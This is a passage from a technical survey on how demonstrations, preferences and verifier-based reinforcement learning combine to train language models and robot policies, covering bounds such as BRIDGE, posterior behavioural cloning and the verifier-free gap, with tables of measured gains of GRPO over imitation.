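Fine-tuning helped much less with weak users' edits, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than fine-tuning in three of the four settings, but on summaries with strong users it did worse than no training. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost method because it was hard to implement, so these experiments don't show whether the learned reward has the predicted advantage.

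### Improving a clone with preferences

Demonstrations can also limit how far preference learning moves the policy. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called BRIDGE:

1. Train a clone on n demonstrations and estimate the transitions from the same data.
2. Keep every policy whose trajectory distribution is within a certain Hellinger distance of the clone's. This distance shrinks as 1/√n, but is large enough that the expert's policy is very likely to be included.
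3. In each round, pick the two remaining policies whose comparison would be most informative, ask which of their trajectories is better, and discard policies that the answers rule out.

The second step works like a KL penalty with a fixed limit, but the number of demonstrations sets the limit. Over T rounds, the gaps of the policies tried add up to at most about

√(T·log(1 + T/n)) + √(T/(n·γ_min))

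apart from constants and logarithms, where γ_min is the lowest probability with which the expert reaches any state and action that it ever uses at a given step. For T = 100 and γ_min = 0.01, the bound falls from 18 with 100 demonstrations to 2 with 10,000.

This shows that demonstrations make preference learning more efficient, but not that preferences improve on the clone, since with enough demonstrations the clone would match the expert. The experiments provide some evidence that they do. In two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE had a lower total gap over the rounds than either the clone or preference learning without demonstrations.

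The theory requires a small number of states and known features that determine people's preferences. In the experiments, performance depended heavily on these features. Too small a permitted distance from the cloned policy could exclude the best policy, while too large a distance made the demonstrations less useful.

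## Exceeding the expert, and the role of the starting policy

A learner that has only demonstrations can outperform its expert, but no theorem can guarantee this without an assumption about what the expert does wrong. Suppose a driver always keeps to 50 km/h on an open road. The driver may be timid, in which case driving at 70 would earn more reward, or may know that the surface is bad, in which case it would cause crashes. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether speeding up would help or hurt. The only safe target is the driver's own performance.

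Inferring a reward from the recordings doesn't remove the ambiguity. The guarantee of the imitation game, J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_r·H, only limits how far the learner falls below the expert. A narrow reward class can help the learner exceed the expert. In the earlier maze, suppose the expert takes a wrong turn one time in ten. A learner that considers only the 500 possible goals can still identify the right one, plan the shortest path and arrive sooner than the expert. But this assumes that the wrong turns were mistakes. If they were detours around a hazard, the learner would walk into it.

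Labels that record whether an attempt succeeded can settle such questions. The labels come from a verifier, which may be a person, a program or a trained model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) notes that a verifier can accept any answer equivalent to the correct one. That includes answers no expert wrote, so theorists can compare the learner with the best policy instead of the expert.

Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, analyse both kinds of guarantee for a learner that has a score for finished texts and a second language model as a guide. In AggreVaTeD, the learner writes the start of a text, tries one token and lets the guide finish. With enough training,

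J(π̂) ≥ J(guide) + H·ε_gain

where ε_gain is the average improvement per step that the learner's policy class can achieve by choosing one action before the guide takes over. The learner can therefore beat the guide, but only through changes that pay off when the guide finishes. A shortcut that needs two unusual turns earns nothing if the guide turns back after the first.

In PPO++, the guide writes the start of the text and the learner finishes it. The learner then falls short of the best possible policy by at most order H²·C_s·ε, where ε is the average improvement still available from changing one action and C_s is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the guide visit a state. If the guide never visits a state that the best policy visits, C_s is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. In experiments, a GPT-2 model guided by GPT-3 became better than GPT-3 at writing positive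 film reviews, although GPT-3 had not been trained on the positivity score.

### A margin that grows as √H

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two learners that start from the same base language model. The verifier-free learner gets n correct solutions from an expert. The verifier-based learner gets n of the base model's own solutions with their rewards, but no expert solutions.

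H is the number of tokens the model may use on a problem. The reward is 0 at each token until the model reaches a correct solution, and 1 at each token from then on. The model therefore gets more total reward for reaching a correct solution in fewer tokens. With H = 1,000, the total is about 800 if it takes 200 tokens and about 200 if it takes 800. The reward range R is about H.

The expert is the best policy that stays close to the base model, with a coverage coefficient of at most 1 + κ. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for suitable base models, every verifier-free method falls short of this expert by at least order H/√n on some problem, while one verifier-based method falls short by at most order H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the verifier-free gap grows at least as fast as √H, while the verifier-based gap stays bounded.

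The base model has to meet two conditions. One is heterogeneity, meaning that its solutions to the same problem earn very different rewards, for example because they use different strategies or lengths. The σ² that Foster, Block and Misra use for stochastic experts measures this. Suppose half of the base model's solutions take 200 tokens and half take 800. Its reward averages 500, with a standard deviation of 300. For κ = 0.25, the expert gives the 200-token solution 75% of the time and averages 650.

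As in the earlier task that began with a fork, a clone has to estimate how often the expert makes each choice, and the effect of its error on the reward grows in proportion to H. Here the effect is typically about 260/√n, but it would be zero if all solutions took equally long. Always giving the more common solution would work in this example, but the lower bound also covers experts whose most common choice isn't the best.

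The other condition, anti-concentration, is that the base model has a non-negligible chance c of earning clearly more than its own average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy as close to the base model as the expert can earn more than √κ standard deviations above that average, which is 650 in the example. The base model reaches 650 in half of its samples, so c = 0.5. A policy that gives only those samples is at least as good as the expert, and makes each of them at most 1/c times as likely as before. Multiplying the verifier's average error on the base model's samples by 1/c gives

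J(expert) − J(π̂) ≤ a constant × H·log(|F|/δ)/(c·n)

where F is the class of candidate rewards. The learner is pessimistic, in the sense of the previous section, so the bound doesn't depend on which responses it ends up favouring. In the example, a few labels are enough to show that the fast solution earns more. A learner that always gives it earns 800, which is 150 more than the expert.

Without anti-concentration, the labelled samples might contain no good solution. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Setlur and colleagues estimate that c is about a quarter of the base model's accuracy when κ = 0.5. This makes 1/c about 13 for a problem the model solves 30% of the time and about 4,000 for one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Because the theorem uses the lowest c over all problems, a few very hard problems can make it uninformative.

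The growth of the margin also depends on the scale of the reward. Ignoring constants, when n = H = 100 the verifier-free gap is 10 and the verifier-based gap is 1. When n = H = 10,000 they are 100 and 1, but as a share of the maximum reward the verifier-free gap has fallen from 10% to 1%. If the reward were one point for a correct answer at any speed, an expert who was always correct would have σ = 0, and this argument would show no separation. Setlur and colleagues reply that the margin isn't only about speed, because with a larger token budget the expert can keep improving only by solving new problems.

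### Tests of the two conditions

Setlur and colleagues first tested the prediction on a synthetic task in which a model must produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. The expert's demonstrations were the base model's correct samples. With the number of training prompts fixed at 1,024, the gap between the fine-tuned clone and the expert widened as H grew. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward nearly matched the expert up to a much larger H, then fell slightly behind, probably because the learned reward became less accurate. When the researchers made the base model less heterogeneous, cloning outperformed reinforcement learning.

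The MATH experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The cloned model was trained on long texts that each joined a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one. Best-of-N sampling with a trained verifier was about eight times as efficient as cloning in test-time tokens and about six times as efficient in training data, but cloning did better on problems with low heterogeneity.

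These results are consistent with the theory about when each method performs better. But the MATH comparison involves no reinforcement learning, and the two methods also differ in how they use their tokens. Best-of-N uses them for separate short attempts, while the clone uses them for one long sequence of revisions, which may explain part of the difference in results.

### What the starting policy never tries

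Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million, all the answers in a group of eight will almost always be wrong and score the same, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Partial credit can help, because reinforcing a good first step makes the next step easier to find.

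*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses the number of reward labels a learner needs separately from the amount of computation. It studies policies whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d features. If the learner chooses informative responses to label, about d²/ε² labels are enough to get within ε of the best policy under a KL penalty, however rare good responses are. This works because labels on some responses also reveal the rewards of others with similar features.

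The learner still has to produce the good responses. Let C_max be the largest ratio between a response's probability under that best policy and under the starting policy. For a KL penalty of weight β, the number of samples that any algorithm must draw from the model is at least of order

min{ C_max, e^(R/β) }

The second term appears because the penalty prevents larger changes. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this term is about 22,000. Ordinary online training can need about that many reward labels too, because it explores only by chance. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from the same paper, avoids the extra labels by using additional samples from the starting model to decide what to label. Its computation still grows polynomially with C_max.

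### Keeping the expert's rare actions

In practice the starting policy is often a clone, and cloning on few demonstrations can remove actions that the expert uses. If the expert takes an action 10% of the time in some state, and ten demonstrations visit that state, there is a 35% chance that none of them contains the action. A clone that copies the observed frequencies then gives that action zero probability, so practice with the clone will never reveal the action's value.

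Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that reinforcement learning can fail even to match the expert when it is limited to the clone's actions. On some problems, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every policy limited to those actions falls more than ε short of the expert.

Making the clone act at random some of the time lets it try missing actions, but also does harm in states where it already acts correctly. The clone keeps its guarantee of order S·H²·log n/n, where S is the number of states, only if the noise shrinks as n grows, which also shrinks the chance of trying a missing action.

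Posterior behavioural cloning adds randomness only where the data leave the expert's behaviour uncertain. It starts from a uniform prior over what the expert might do and averages over the policies that remain plausible. For a small set of states and A actions, this gives

π(action | state) = (times the expert took the action + 1) / (visits to the state + A)

With four actions and ten visits, an action that never appeared gets a probability of 1/14, or 7%. After 1,000 visits it gets 0.1%. The final policy mixes these probabilities with the ordinary clone's, using a weight of about 1/H in long tasks.

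Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's gap is of the same order as the clone's. The extra randomness does little harm because it is largest in states where the clone may well be wrong. Up to logarithmic factors, the mixture also takes each of the expert's rarer actions at least about 1/(A + H) times as often as the expert does. No policy with the clone's guarantee can raise this factor much above 1/A in general, so the method is nearly optimal when H is no larger than A. There may be room for improvement on long tasks with few actions.

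Robot actions are continuous, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by training many predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations. They added noise to the recorded actions in proportion to the predictors' disagreement and trained a single policy on the noisy data. After practice runs with a reward for success, the robot sampled several actions from this policy at each step and took the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates before and after this practice.

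| Starting policy | 16 simulated tasks | Real robot, corn into pot | Real robot, pick up banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 22% → 36% | 3/20 → 5/20 | 2/20 → 10/20 |
| Clone with equal noise everywhere | 21% → 48% | – | – |
| Posterior clone | 24% → 63% | 7/20 → 13/20 | 4/20 → 16/20 |

Each simulated task used 2,000 practice runs, and each real task used 100. The real-robot policies learned from only ten demonstrations, when missing actions are most likely. Their results are very uncertain because each entry is based on only 20 trials. On some easier simulated tasks, equal noise did about as well.

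On one simulated lifting task, the researchers collected practice data with the ordinary clone, then chose from the posterior clone's actions. This gave 83% success, as good as using the posterior clone throughout. On this task, the posterior clone helped mainly by offering a wider choice of actions at the end, not by improving exploration during practice.

### Measured gains over imitation

How much reinforcement learning adds to imitation varies widely between experiments. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran a pre-registered comparison of GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a counting task, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws answers from the starting model and clones those the verifier accepts. Both methods used the same prompts and verifier, and in two of the three comparisons they also drew the same number of answers. Chaudhry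 tuned the fine-tuning over 27 runs and did not tune GRPO, but GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied instruction following with a model of about 7 billion parameters. The reward came from a 20-billion-parameter model that checked each answer against a list of requirements. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote the demonstrations for the imitation run.

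Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested what 60 steps of GRPO add after a 3-billion-parameter model has been fine-tuned on 1,200 perfect answers. The model's task was to diagnose failed training runs.

In *IN-RIL*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a method for training robots that inserts one imitation update after every few reinforcement learning updates. The method keeps the two kinds of update from interfering with each other, for example by applying them to separate networks. The table shows two of their furniture-assembly tasks, for which the clones learned from 50 demonstrations.

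| Study and test | Before either method | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Its starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, counting, mixed difficulty | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 | Original model |
| Dash and colleagues, instruction following | 73.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 | Original model |
| Sagtani and Garg, hard tasks | 30.9 | 82.8 | 83.0 | Fine-tuned model |
| Sagtani and Garg, shifted tasks | 34.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | Fine-tuned model |
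| Gao and colleagues, lamp | – | 5 | 63 (interleaved: 98) | Clone |
| Gao and colleagues, table leg | – | 47 | 95 (interleaved: 94) | Clone |

All figures are either percentages of the maximum score or success rates. Those for reinforcement learning on robots come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are somewhat inflated.

In Sagtani and Garg's main analysis, which leaves out some types of task, GRPO gained 0.22 points on the hard tasks (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the shifted tasks (0.02 to 0.68). GRPO could not exceed the expert here, because the demonstrations already earned full marks. On the hard tasks, it could only close the remaining gap of about 17 points, and it closed almost none of it.

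A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model's errors were systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it hadn't mastered, three attempts earned identical scores, which leaves GRPO little difference in score to learn from. Starting with demonstrations was also essential, since GRPO reached only 32.5% when applied to the original model. The study used one training run and a small learning rate, so longer training might change the result.

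Chaudhry's starting model was much better suited to reinforcement learning. It solved 98 of 100 sampled problems at least once in 64 attempts, although its success rate per attempt on the full test set was only 42.5%. Training with GRPO raised that rate to 70–77% but didn't increase the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. The training made rare successes reliable, and most of the gain came on hard problems.

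This doesn't show that GRPO beats every form of filtered cloning. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the mixed-difficulty fine-tuning set came from hard prompts, so the clone was trained mostly on what it could already do. Repeating the sampling and cloning three times, each time from the latest model, narrowed the 10.9-point difference on prompts the original model sometimes solved by 3.2 points. Chaudhry also cites earlier studies in which filtered cloning with fresh samples at every iteration came close to GRPO.

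In the instruction-following comparison, the 2.3-point advantage over imitation is modest, since each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The two methods differed more in their side effects. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics test from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6%, although neither method trained the model on mathematics. Dash and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning forces the model to match another model's text, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't change behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise.

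How much the interleaved method helps depends heavily on the reinforcement learning algorithm it supplements. On a two-armed transport task, it raised the success rate from 12% to 88% with IDQL, but only from 89% to 95% with DPPO. These gains are over reinforcement learning alone, so they measure what continued imitation adds. On the lamp task, where the cloned policy succeeded 5% of the time, reinforcement learning and continued imitation each added a great deal, while reinforcement learning alone was enough on the table leg task.
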